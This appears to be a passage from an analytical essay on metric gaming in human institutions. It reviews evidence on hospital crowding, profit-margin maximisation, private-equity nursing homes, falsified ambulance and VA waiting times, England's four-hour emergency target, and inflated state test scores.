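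The smaller effect does not contradict the German result, partly because the Swiss sample included all kinds of patients, most of whom were at little risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the German effect looks larger than it is because that study used occupancy at admission. But Kuntz and colleagues, who ran the German study, updated each patient's exposure daily, though they did not count how many crowded days a patient had.

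The Swiss study supports the claim that crowding is dangerous, but it offers little evidence about a threshold. The researchers chose the 85th percentile as the dividing line and checked it against other percentiles, but they did not estimate where the risk begins to rise. The resulting cut-offs range from 42.1% to 95.9% of each hospital's busiest day, and Sharma (2021), in *INVEstigating Safety Tipping points in Swiss hospitals*, takes this as evidence that hospitals come under strain at very different levels. That may be true, and pooling gives a reason to expect it. But a cut-off of 42.1% only shows that the hospital was usually far emptier than on its busiest day, not that deaths began to rise at that level.

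*The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* (Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani, 2022) compared annual averages for English public hospitals from 2010/11 to 2017/18. Where occupancy was 5 percentage points higher, overall mortality was about 1.1% higher and surgical mortality about 3.1% higher. The study fitted a straight line to the data, so these figures cannot show the occupancy at which harm begins.

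Most of this association came from differences between hospitals. When a hospital became fuller over the years, its surgical mortality rose, but its overall mortality did not detectably change. Fuller hospitals might therefore have higher mortality for some other reason, and the two economists do not claim that occupancy causes the deaths.

Annual averages would also blur a sharp daily threshold. Suppose a hospital's daily occupancy is normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A hospital that averages 85% will then exceed 92.5% on about 7% of days, and one that averages 90% will exceed it on about 31%. Deaths would rise smoothly with the annual average even if all the harm began abruptly at 92.5%.

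Other studies give different thresholds, or none:

- *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* reports that survival was fairly stable until about 70% of the country's intensive care beds were full, and then got worse. A national figure of 70% may conceal some units that were already full.
- *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients* puts the threshold at 90% occupancy in one Nordic emergency department.
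- *Emergency department crowding and mortality in 14 Swedish emergency departments* links crowding to deaths within 7 days but not within 30. For admitted patients, the risk of death within 30 days was 11% higher in Stockholm county when crowding was high, while Östergötland showed no sign of an association.
- *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* describes the risk for COVID-19 patients as a straight line, which by design has no threshold.

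Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani also mention an American study in which patients on fuller wards were less likely to die, and an English hospital trust where mortality fell after managers lowered occupancy to 90%. The English case is closer to an experiment than the others, but it involves only one trust.

Together, the studies make it likely that very high occupancy increases deaths in at least some hospitals. The evidence for a threshold is weaker, and weaker still for one that applies everywhere. Occupancy may not be the most important thing to watch. In *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality using systems-based factors*, its association with mortality in English hospitals was about a third as large as that of doctors per bed.

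### Keeping capacity for the worst days

If most of the harm occurs above a threshold, a hospital does not need extra staff all year. In the German sample, departments were above 92.5% on only 4% of days. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that adding 1% more capacity and fully staffing it every day would cost €1.37 million per life saved, while staffing it only on days above the threshold would save the same number of lives at €0.79 million each. The lower figure assumes that hospitals could find qualified staff at short notice, on the days when temporary staff are hardest to get.

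The researchers also simulated pooling by grouping hospitals less than 30 kilometres apart and recalculating occupancy as if departments of the same type shared their beds. The number of patients who experienced occupancy above the threshold fell from 14,321 to 10,114, and the model predicted 27 fewer deaths, about a third of the 78 it had attributed to crowding.

That estimate depends heavily on the threshold. If the risk of death rose in a straight line with occupancy, moving patients from a full hospital to an emptier one would reduce the risk in the first and raise it by the same amount in the second. The simulation also leaves out the cost of moving patients, and hospitals that compete for patients may be unwilling to share them.

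## What happens when profit margin is maximised?

A firm that maximises its profit margin can harm itself because margin is a ratio, which can rise while both profit and revenue fall. This can happen even if nothing about the business is random, whereas a busy repair desk gets into trouble because customers arrive at random.

### Why margin can rise while profit falls

Suppose a firm sells two products, each with revenue of 100. Product A earns a profit of 30 and product B earns 10, so the firm earns 40 on revenue of 200, a margin of 20%. If it drops B, its margin rises to 30% and its profit falls from 40 to 30.

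If dropping a product also removes its costs, the firm can raise its margin by dropping any product with a below-average margin, however much profit that product made. Each cut raises the average, so sales that were above it can fall below it. Some of A's customers presumably cost less to serve than others, so the firm can raise its margin again by turning away the more expensive ones. At the limit, the firm makes only the one sale with the highest margin.

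Dropping B would still make sense if the firm could earn more than 10 by spending the 90 elsewhere, but the margin doesn't show whether it could.

Prices work the same way. Suppose a product costs 50 to make, and the firm sells 200 − *p* units at a price of *p*.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 125 | 3,125 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 125 | 75 | 5,625 | 60% |
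| 150 | 50 | 5,000 | 67% |
| 175 | 25 | 3,125 | 71% |
| 199 | 1 | 149 | 75% |

Profit peaks at a price of 125. A firm that charges 75 gains a lot by pursuing a higher margin, which is probably why the metric has a good reputation. Above 125, the margin keeps rising but profit falls.

Shared costs can stop this early. Suppose A and B split a rent of 30 equally, and their profits of 30 and 10 are what remains after rent. If the firm drops B, A has to cover the whole rent, so the firm's profit falls to 15 and its margin to 15%. The fall in overall margin correctly shows that dropping B is a mistake. Head office would miss this if it judged each product by its own margin with the rent split evenly, because B would still look like the weaker product.

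An owner can avoid all these problems by tracking profit in money instead of as a percentage. But annual profit is also a proxy for the firm's long-term health, because some of this year's savings create costs in later years.

### Savings that cost more later

Suppose the firm with both products spends 5 less on maintenance. This year's profit rises from 40 to 45 and the margin from 20% to 22.5%. If the neglect adds a 10% chance each year of a breakdown that costs 80, the expected cost is 8 a year, so the firm is 3 worse off on average.

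In nine years out of ten, though, the accounts show only the saving. A manager who makes the same cut every year and leaves after three years has a 73% chance of never seeing a breakdown. Even after seven years the chance is 48%.

The cut would have been right if the added risk were below 6.25%, the point at which the expected cost equals the saving. The firm would learn only slowly from experience whether the risk is above or below that level. The chance of five years without a breakdown is 77% if the yearly risk is 5%, and 59% if it is 10%.

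A manager pushing towards a 100% margin can most easily cut spending whose benefits arrive after the accounts close, such as research, maintenance, training and advertising. Sacking the people who serve today's customers would reduce revenue almost immediately. From this extreme case, we would therefore expect a manager under pressure to cut long-term spending first.

### What finance executives say they would cut

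Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed American finance executives, mostly in November 2003. They received answers from 401 firms, a response rate of about 10%, and based most of their analysis on 312 that were publicly traded. One question asked what the company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to fall short of its earnings target near the end of a quarter:

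- 79.9% agreed that it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance.
- 55.3% agreed that it would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value.
- 7.9% agreed that it would change accounting assumptions, for example about pensions.

This is the order the extreme case suggests, but the 79.9% figure may overstate the harm, because the question did not say that the spending was worthwhile and some of it may have been waste. The 55.3% is better evidence of harm, because those executives accepted that the delay would cost the firm something. In response to another question, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother.

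The executives also considered a project that would return 16% at a firm whose cost of capital was 12%. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 per share this quarter, and taking the project would lower earnings by 10 cents per share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average stated probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
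| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, so the drop from 80% to 59% comes from missing the target. The last row is harder to explain, because a firm that will miss by 50 cents anyway has little reason to protect the target, and the researchers expected more executives to go ahead. Perhaps many executives dislike reducing poor earnings further, whether or not there is a target.

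Credibility with investors and managers' reputations mattered more than bonuses. While 86% said that meeting earnings benchmarks built credibility with investors and 77% mentioned managers' reputations, only 40% agreed that it helped employees earn bonuses. In one of 20 separate interviews, an executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many executives thought that sacrificing a little value was less harmful than narrowly missing a target, which could send the share price down sharply. If they were right about the market, it may even have been their best option.

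Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, call the legal destruction of shareholder value "pervasive". That is a strong conclusion to draw from executives' survey answers. The scenarios were hypothetical, nine out of ten people approached did not answer, and the survey came soon after the Enron scandal, when admitting to accounting tricks was especially awkward. It also concerned earnings per share, so it is evidence about deferred costs, not about firms that shrink to improve a ratio.

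### Deaths in nursing homes after private-equity purchases

Private-equity funds buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money, and typically sell them after three to seven years. The funds' managers usually keep 20% of the profit. Economists can therefore use private-equity ownership as a stand-in for stronger profit incentives, but it doesn't measure profit margin, which may not rise after a purchase.

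In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private-equity firms bought in 128 deals, and compared them with other for-profit homes. Their sample contained 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. About one in six of these patients died in the home or within 90 days of leaving.

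The researchers first compared each home before and after its purchase, allowing for changes in the same regional market. The death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But after the purchase the homes also began to admit healthier patients, who had less dementia and needed less help in daily life. That should have lowered the death rate, so this comparison probably understates the harm.

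To get around this, the researchers used distance, since most people choose a home near where they live (the median patient travelled 4.8 miles). For each patient, they calculated how much closer the nearest private-equity home was than the nearest other home. Among the half of patients for whom private-equity homes were relatively close, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the other half. The two halves were almost identical in age, sex and recorded illness. If distance affects survival only by changing which home people choose, any difference in deaths between the halves must come from the homes.

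The simplest version of the method divides the difference in death rates by the difference in choices. A 0.4-percentage-point gap in the death rate, divided by the 20-point gap in choices, would mean that going to a private-equity home raises the risk of death by 2 percentage points. The full analysis, which also compared homes before and after purchase, found an effect of about that size, equal to 11% of the average death rate. Gupta and colleagues (2024) report the same 11% in the published version and estimate about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

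The assumption about distance is plausible but impossible to prove. The researchers found little or no effect when they pretended the purchases had happened earlier, which makes it less likely that the homes were getting worse before the purchases. Still, the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers estimated an increase of 2.3 points for the average patient in the sample, with a standard error of 1.0, so the data fit anything from a very small increase to one of more than 4 points. The patients least inclined to choose a private-equity home may have done slightly better in one.

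Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient-day, while registered nurses, the most qualified group, worked 10% more. Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the loss of front-line hours would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points. That is only an eighth of the estimated 2-point increase, so either other changes caused most of the increase or that estimate is too high.

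The amount billed per stay rose by 8% in the distance-based analysis. Homes kept some short-stay patients longer but had little effect on whether stays went beyond 35 days. Medicare pays in full for only the first 20 days, so this pattern would suit a home seeking more revenue.

The homes' reported net income did not change, but their lease payments rose by about 77%, their interest payments more than tripled, and their management fees increased. A fund can collect fees from a home, or sell its building and take the cash, without the home reporting a higher profit. In 2007, for example, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to rent the buildings it had owned, could not keep up the payments, and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

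So the study is evidence that strong profit incentives can kill people, but not that high margins do. Someone who watched only these homes' margins would have noticed nothing wrong. Gupta and colleagues mention smaller studies by Pradhan and colleagues of five acquisitions in Florida, which found higher operating margins alongside lower staffing. Those studies come closer to testing margin itself, but five deals in one state are limited evidence.

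Other research on nursing homes is more favourable to private equity. Huang and Bowblis (2019) used a similar distance method on five chains in Ohio and found little evidence that quality fell, though they studied long-stay residents and did not look at deaths. Two studies from 2020 found that private-equity homes did at least as well as others during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Cleaner restaurants with slightly fewer staff

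The clearest contrary case comes from restaurants. For *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, Bernstein and Sheen (2014) collected the results of surprise health inspections in Florida from 2002 to 2012. According to Lundquist College's *Private Equity and Restaurants*, the final study covered 118 chains that private-equity firms had bought, with about 3,400 restaurants.

Four years after a purchase, inspectors found on average 25% fewer violations than before, relative to competing restaurants in the same neighbourhood. Bernstein's (2016) summary adds that most of the improvement was in critical violations, such as food kept at the wrong temperature. The restaurants did this with slightly fewer employees and, according to the 2014 draft, also lowered their prices relative to direct competitors.

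The private-equity firms probably caused the improvement, rather than buying chains that were about to improve anyway. The researchers compared restaurants owned by the parent company with others in the same chain owned by independent franchisees, who use the same brand and menu but don't have to follow most of the new owner's instructions. Both kinds had followed similar trends before the purchase, but afterwards the company-owned restaurants improved much more. Franchisees near a company-owned restaurant later caught up, perhaps because they were competing with it.

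Deals led by partners who had run businesses, particularly restaurants, produced larger gains than deals led by people from finance. The pattern was almost the reverse in nursing homes, where funds that specialised in healthcare accounted for the declines in staffing and quality ratings. Expertise seems to help owners get what they want, which may not be what customers need.

### Who notices when quality falls

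A restaurant that lets its kitchen get dirty may be penalised quite soon, because inspectors arrive without warning and can fine it or close it. Bernstein and Sheen also cite earlier work on restaurants that had to display hygiene grades, where better hygiene was associated with higher revenue and fewer hospitalisations for food poisoning. Without displayed grades, diners seem to notice hygiene much less. In Florida, four more critical violations per inspection were associated with a customer rating only a tenth of a star lower. The threat of inspection may therefore matter more than customers' own judgement.

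Nursing homes have inspections and public ratings as well, so making quality visible is not enough by itself. The average home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, at daily rates that do not depend on the quality of care. Patients are often frail, tend to choose the nearest home, and may never need to choose again. Earlier studies found that demand responds weakly or not at all to published ratings. After private-equity firms bought nursing homes, the homes' ratings fell but their admissions rose by 3.3%.

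Regulation may explain why registered nurse hours rose while the less protected front-line hours fell. A home needs a registered nurse on duty for eight consecutive hours every day to qualify for Medicare payments, and regulators watch those staffing levels closely. Gupta and colleagues suggest that managers may also have been trying to maintain quality with a different mix of staff. The pattern still fits the theory that effort moves away from whatever nobody measures. The restaurant results fit it too, because hygiene was what the inspectors checked, and the results could not show whether less visible things got worse.

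Debt may matter as well as visibility. Matsa (2011), whom Bernstein and Sheen cite as a contrast to their result, found that firms that borrowed heavily appeared to let product quality decline. Among nursing homes, staffing and ratings fell more where the home had high liabilities before the purchase. An owner with large interest payments may be unable to wait for a good reputation to bring in money.

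Restaurants and nursing homes differ in too many ways for us to tell, by comparing them, which of these things matters most. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2020) offer a better test because they compared nursing homes with one another. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of the study, private-equity ownership increased nurse availability where homes faced more competition and reduced it where a few homes dominated the market.

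## What happens when resolution time is driven towards zero?

A help desk can cut its resolution time by dropping its slower cases, just as a firm can raise its margin by dropping its less profitable sales. The clock stops when staff close a case, whether or not they have solved it. Since nobody can solve a real problem in zero hours, a desk could reach zero only by closing every case unsolved or recording false times.

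Suppose a desk receives 100 cases, of which 90 take 1 hour each and 10 take 40 hours each. The average resolution time is (90 × 1 + 10 × 40) ÷ 100, or 4.9 hours. If staff close the 10 hard cases unsolved after 0.1 hours each, the average falls to 0.91 hours. Solving every easy case twice as fast instead would only lower it to 4.45 hours.

Staff could also refuse the hard cases, or relabel them as "projects" that do not count. Either would give an average of 1 hour, which is slightly worse than the desk would score by accepting these customers and abandoning them.

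### Mean, median and threshold

The desk could instead report its median time, or the share of cases it closes within a limit such as four hours, but each measure gives the desk a reason to neglect cases in a different way.

| What the desk does | Mean | Median | Closed within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything as before | 4.9 hours | 1 hour | 90% |
| Closes the hard cases unsolved after 0.1 hours | 0.91 hours | 1 hour | 100% |
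| Leaves the hard cases for 400 hours | 40.9 hours | 1 hour | 90% |
| Lets the easy cases drift to 3.9 hours | 7.51 hours | 3.9 hours | 90% |

If the target is mean resolution time, one 40-hour case counts as much as 40 easy one-hour cases, so staff gain most by getting rid of the longest cases. If the target is the median, they have no reason to do that, but they also have no reason to solve the hard cases, because almost half of all customers could wait forever without changing the median.

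Under a threshold, a desk that must close 95% of cases within four hours can abandon five of its ten hard cases and ignore the other five, which have missed the limit anyway. But a threshold also helps anyone checking the figures, because if staff rush or falsify cases that are about to miss it, unusually many will close just before the limit and unusually few just after.

### Counting the customers who come back

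Repeat contacts expose cases that staff closed too early. Suppose each of the 10 abandoned customers comes back five times, and staff log each return as a new case and close it after 0.1 hours. The desk now has 150 cases totalling 96 hours, so its average resolution time falls again, to 0.64 hours, but contacts per customer rise from 1 to 1.5.

A count of reopened cases would work too, but only if staff reopen the old case instead of starting a new one. Neither measure counts customers who give up. To find them, the firm has to ask a sample of customers whether their problem is solved.

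### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

From 2001, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 to 2005 the target also counted towards a public rating of zero to three stars. The government named zero-star services as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found false response times. The inspectors plotted the number of calls each service reached at each response time. In accurate records the numbers decline unevenly with no jump at eight minutes, but some services had a bulge or a sharp spike there. Where the break looked clear, the inspectors used the number of calls reached between seven and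 eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, and compared that with the actual number. They concluded that staff had "corrected" times in about a third of services.

A spike alone does not prove cheating. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff often rounded the times they wrote down.

Much of the improvement was probably real. The inspectors estimated that corrections had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The number of services meeting the target rose from three in the year before the ratings began to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05.

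The 6% covers only altered times, though. Services also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share they put there varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the response time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. A government audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 services had recorded times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category afterwards.

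Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without a public rating, and their services reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%. This comparison suggests that the English improvement came from the threat to reputations and jobs, which also gave staff a reason to cheat. Bevan and Hamblin argue that people are unlikely to take a measurement system seriously if it gives them no reason to game it, so governments should build in checks from the start.

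The improvement did not extend to less urgent calls. The ratings set no eight-minute target for these calls, and how often ambulances reached them within eight minutes hardly changed. Their target of 14 or 19 minutes carried less weight, and the number of services that met it fell from 18 to 11 between 2001–02 and 2003–04.

There was good reason to think that faster ambulances would save lives. In a Scottish study cited by Bevan and Hamblin, only 6% of people whose hearts had stopped and whom an ambulance had reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8–10% would have survived if crews had arrived within eight or five minutes. But the English ratings did not include survival. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also recording how often crews get a patient's heart beating again, because if response times improve and that rate doesn't, somebody should ask how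 the times improved. There is good evidence that English ambulances became faster, but without such a measure there isn't good evidence that they saved more people.

NHS England announced redesigned ambulance targets in July 2017. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*, updated in June 2025, services have consistently missed the new targets since early 2021.

### Veterans missing from the waiting list

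The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. It aimed to see patients within 14 days of their "desired date", which a clerk typed into the scheduling system. Suppose a veteran phoned on 1 March and the first free appointment was on 24 June, 115 days later. If the clerk entered 24 June as the desired date, the system recorded a wait of zero days.

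The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), compares the official waits of 226 new patients at the VA health system in Phoenix, Arizona, with the inspectors' own figures. The official average was 24 days, but the inspectors found an average of 115. Officially, 43% had waited more than 14 days, but the inspectors found that about 84% had. The official waits appeared in the Phoenix leaders' performance appraisals, which affected their awards and pay.

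The inspectors published their final report three months later, as the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). They had interviewed 79 employees who helped to schedule appointments:

- 30 said they had entered the wrong desired date, which produced false waits of zero days.
- 11 said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had instructions to do so. They kept the appointment as it was and moved the desired date.
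- 28 said they had worked from printouts of patients' details. Staff kept these in their desks for days or even weeks before they booked an appointment or put the veteran on the waiting list.

About 1,400 veterans were on the official list for a primary care appointment. The inspectors found over 3,500 others waiting who were not on it, so the list included fewer than three in ten of the people waiting. The help desk equivalent would be never opening the case.

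The inspectors opened investigations at 93 sites and found that staff at many of them manipulated waiting times, as staff in Phoenix had. Some staff also altered their clinics' utilisation rates to appear to meet a target.

When an ambulance crew's nine-minute response is recorded as eight, the patient still gets an ambulance, but a veteran who wasn't on any waiting list might never get an appointment. The inspectors reviewed 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclusively say that poor or late care caused the deaths.

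The press had reported that 40 veterans died while waiting, and the inspectors did find 40 who died while on the official list. But some patients on waiting lists were already getting other care; a patient waiting for a primary care doctor could already be seeing a VA heart specialist, for example.

The director in Phoenix had made better access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal" and claimed large improvements, but the inspectors found her claims about waiting times inaccurate or unsupported. After the interim report, the department removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

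### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

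The extreme case suggests that doctors would stop the clock by sending people home untreated or admitting them to a ward for no medical reason. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found clear signs of unnecessary admissions, but also found that the target saved lives.

The researchers analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had nothing to compare these visits with, because the target applied to every hospital and nobody had collected systematic waiting times before it began. They therefore used *bunching*, a method economists developed to study taxes. It compares the observed distribution of times with an estimate of the distribution without the target.

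*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that departures bunched just before the four-hour limit, with more than 10% of patients leaving in the last ten minutes. The researchers counted departures in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts below three hours and above six hours 40 minutes. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval in between without the target.

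Suppose, using invented numbers, that the curve predicts 10,000 patients will leave during the fourth hour and 6,000 between four hours and six hours 40 minutes. If the actual counts are 14,000 and 2,000, the target has caused about 4,000 patients to leave earlier.

Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target cut time in the department by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the affected range. Patients who left within the limit but would have stayed past it without the target left 59 minutes sooner on average. Across all emergency patients, including the many who would have left quickly anyway, the reduction was 7 minutes. An earlier draft, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), gave 19 minutes instead of 21.

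### How the study counted deaths

Patients who would have stayed longest tend to be sicker, so moving their departures earlier raises the death rate among those who leave before four hours, even if nobody's treatment changes. The study had to allow for this. In the invented example, suppose that without the target, 2% of the 10,000 patients who leave before four hours anyway would die within 30 days, as would 4% of the 4,000 whose departures moved. That gives 200 + 160 = 360 expected deaths among 14,000 patients. If only 310 die, deaths have fallen by 14%. Comparing the new death rate of 2.2% with the original 2% would wrongly suggest that the target had increased deaths.

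The study estimated that deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, or about 0.4 percentage points, and that deaths within one year fell by 3.1%. The IFS reports the second result as a fall in the one-year death rate from 9% to 8.7%, which it equates to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

These very different percentages represent a similar number of lives saved, about 0.4 percentage points at 30 days and 0.3 at one year. The relative fall is smaller at one year mainly because many more patients die within a year than within a month. The abstract of the published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives the 14% without its time period, so readers could easily mistake it for a larger lasting effect than the study found.

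One of the two assumptions the method depends on is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours, for example by taking doctors away from them. The researchers tested this by checking how long new arrivals waited when many other patients were close to the limit. People who would normally leave after three to four hours waited disproportionately longer, but people who would normally leave sooner did not.

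The other assumption is that the patients who moved forward were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If doctors had moved only the healthier ones, the fall in deaths could be an illusion. The researchers checked traits the target could not change and found no difference in age or in how many patients arrived by ambulance. The patients who moved were slightly more likely to be women and had slightly worse medical histories. Worse histories would, if anything, make the study understate the benefit.

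Staff could also have falsified the times, as some ambulance services did. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and the researchers estimated from the pattern of digits that less than 1% of records were wrong. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, even though a little cheating would have spared them the fines.

### Faster care or extra admissions?

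Among affected patients, the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. Doctors also ordered about 5% more tests, such as X-rays and blood tests, probably to reach a decision sooner. But the researchers found no increase in treatments in the emergency department, and no significant increase in hospital procedures or length of stay. Many of the extra admissions therefore seem to have been placeholders, made to meet the target. They raised the cost of each affected patient's care by about 5%.

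These admissions might still have saved lives, because a patient on a ward has nurses nearby. Gruber and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing groups of patients for whom the target had changed one thing much more than the other.

The researchers first divided patients into 36 diagnosis groups. In the more serious groups, waiting times and deaths fell more than in other groups, but admissions did not rise more. They then compared days when the wards were full with days when they had room. On full days the target produced fewer extra admissions, but waiting times and deaths fell about as much as on other days. Both comparisons suggest that faster care saved the lives. The IFS adds that patients with sepsis, strokes and other diseases of the blood vessels, where delay is dangerous, benefited most, and that patients with several kinds of cancer did not benefit.

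The researchers estimated that the policy cost $43,000 per year of life saved, after allowing for the extra costs and assuming the benefit lasted only a year. That is low by American standards and close to the upper limit of what the British health service normally pays.

The study compares the target with a situation in which hospitals kept the same staff, computers and priorities but had no four-hour limit. It therefore leaves out anything hospitals gained by hiring staff or buying equipment to meet the target. If the limit were short enough, doctors would have to decide before the test results arrived, and deaths would presumably rise. The data are not enough to tell how short that limit is, or whether a limit of three hours, or one, would save more people than four.

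### Mixed results from Australia

Western Australia introduced a four-hour rule in 2009, and a national target followed in 2012, aiming for 90% of patients to leave the emergency department within four hours by 2015. In *The National Emergency Access Target (NEAT) and the 4-hour rule*, Sullivan, Staib and colleagues (2016) compared how well 59 hospitals met the target with how many emergency patients died after admission, adjusted for risk. InSight+, a news site of the *Medical Journal of Australia*, reports that they linked the target with lower mortality in hospital.

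Open Forum's *The National Emergency Access Target keeps hospitals moving* describes a study of 16 hospitals and almost 4 million visits. Overcrowding fell after the four-hour rules came in, but it remained unclear whether fewer patients died within 30 days of their visit.

The difference between the two measures of mortality may matter, because if Australian doctors also admitted healthier patients to meet the time target, the death rate among admitted patients would fall even if the target prevented no deaths. For example, 50 deaths among 1,000 admitted patients is 5%. If the hospital admits another 122 people who were never in danger, the rate drops to 4.5%. Adjusting for risk corrects this only if the records show how healthy the extra patients were. Extra admissions don't distort the rate of deaths within 30 days among everyone who visits the emergency department, which makes the uncertain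 result harder to dismiss.

### The English target since the study

In December 2019, only 79.8% of patients in England left A&E within four hours, the lowest figure since records began. The Health Secretary suggested that the government might scrap the target. An interim review had proposed treating the most severe cases faster and setting a target for the mean waiting time of all patients.

The IFS warned that a target for particular conditions might lead hospitals to change the diagnoses they recorded. It also thought the four-hour limit worked partly because it applied to everyone, including people whose dangerous condition was not obvious when they arrived. A target for named conditions could leave those people waiting. The longest stays affect a mean the most, and the patients who stay longest are often the hardest to diagnose.

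### Why speed helped emergency patients but not veterans

Managers' careers or pay depended on waiting times in both Phoenix and English hospitals, so high stakes alone do not explain why the results differed so much. The value of speed does not explain it either, since many veterans also needed prompt care.

One likely reason is that emergency staff had real ways to go faster. A doctor could order a test sooner or press a ward to take a patient. A clerk in Phoenix could not create more appointments, but could change a date. Discussing the Australian target with InSight+, an emergency physician said he thought it was wrong to put all the pressure on the emergency department, and that patients got a better deal when every part of the hospital was involved.

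The easiest way to stop the clock also affected patients very differently in the two cases. English emergency departments often kept patients on a ward for an unnecessary night, which cost the health service money but left them under medical care. Staff in Phoenix recorded a false date or put a printout in a drawer, which left the veteran without care.

Even the four-hour target could be met by delaying the start of the measured wait. Bevan and Hamblin report that in the target's early years some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time. Records that start when the patient comes through the door would not include those minutes, and an ambulance parked outside cannot answer another call.

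These explanations are tentative because they rest on so few cases, but a help desk could still use them. It could forbid staff to close an unsolved case unless the customer agrees, and let them stop the clock on their own resolution time by handing the case to a specialist. Staff under pressure would probably hand over too many cases, and the specialists would be expensive, but the ten customers with hard problems would still have someone working on them.

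## How can a harm be traced back to the metric?

Suppose a help desk halves its resolution time in a year when unusually many customers cancel. Staff may have driven them away by closing cases without solving them, but a price rise or a new competitor could also have caused the cancellations. Six tests help separate these explanations.

1. Compare the metric with an unrewarded measure of the same goal. If a college rewards attendance, Manheim points out, students may turn up and sleep. An exam with no reward attached would show whether they learned more.
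2. Look for changes exactly where the incentive changes. A competitor has no reason to affect cases just under a four-hour limit differently from cases just over it, but a target does, as the bunching in English emergency departments showed.
3. Check whether the harm grows with the strength of the incentive. Staff with a 20% bonus for speed should leave more problems unsolved than staff with a 5% bonus.
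4. Find where the cost has moved. It may turn up in another department, in a later year, or among people nobody counts.
5. Read case records to see how people reached the number. Twenty closed cases, read in full, may reveal more than a year of averages.
6. Rule out rival causes, especially a change in who is measured, like the early discharge of healthier patients from full hospital wards.

### State tests and a national test

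American schools are a good place to try the first test because many pupils sit two kinds of exam. States attach consequences to the results of their own exams, while the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam given to a sample of pupils, has much lower stakes. If pupils are really learning more, scores on both should rise.

Koretz and Barron (1998) made this comparison for Kentucky in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP. He called the state gains "bogus".

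Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found a similar gap in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate and the scores affected teachers' evaluations. They measured gains in standard deviations so that tests with different scales could be compared. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test but 0.13 on NAEP, the national test. Gains for black and Hispanic pupils reached 0.49 on the state test and 0.15 on NAEP. In every group, the gain on NAEP was less than half the gain on the state test.

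State scores have continued to rise faster than NAEP scores. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) uses data from 2009 to 2024 and puts the average difference at about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. It cites two earlier studies, one of 26 states and one of four, that both found 0.08. The difference for white pupils in Texas works out at 0.09 every two years.

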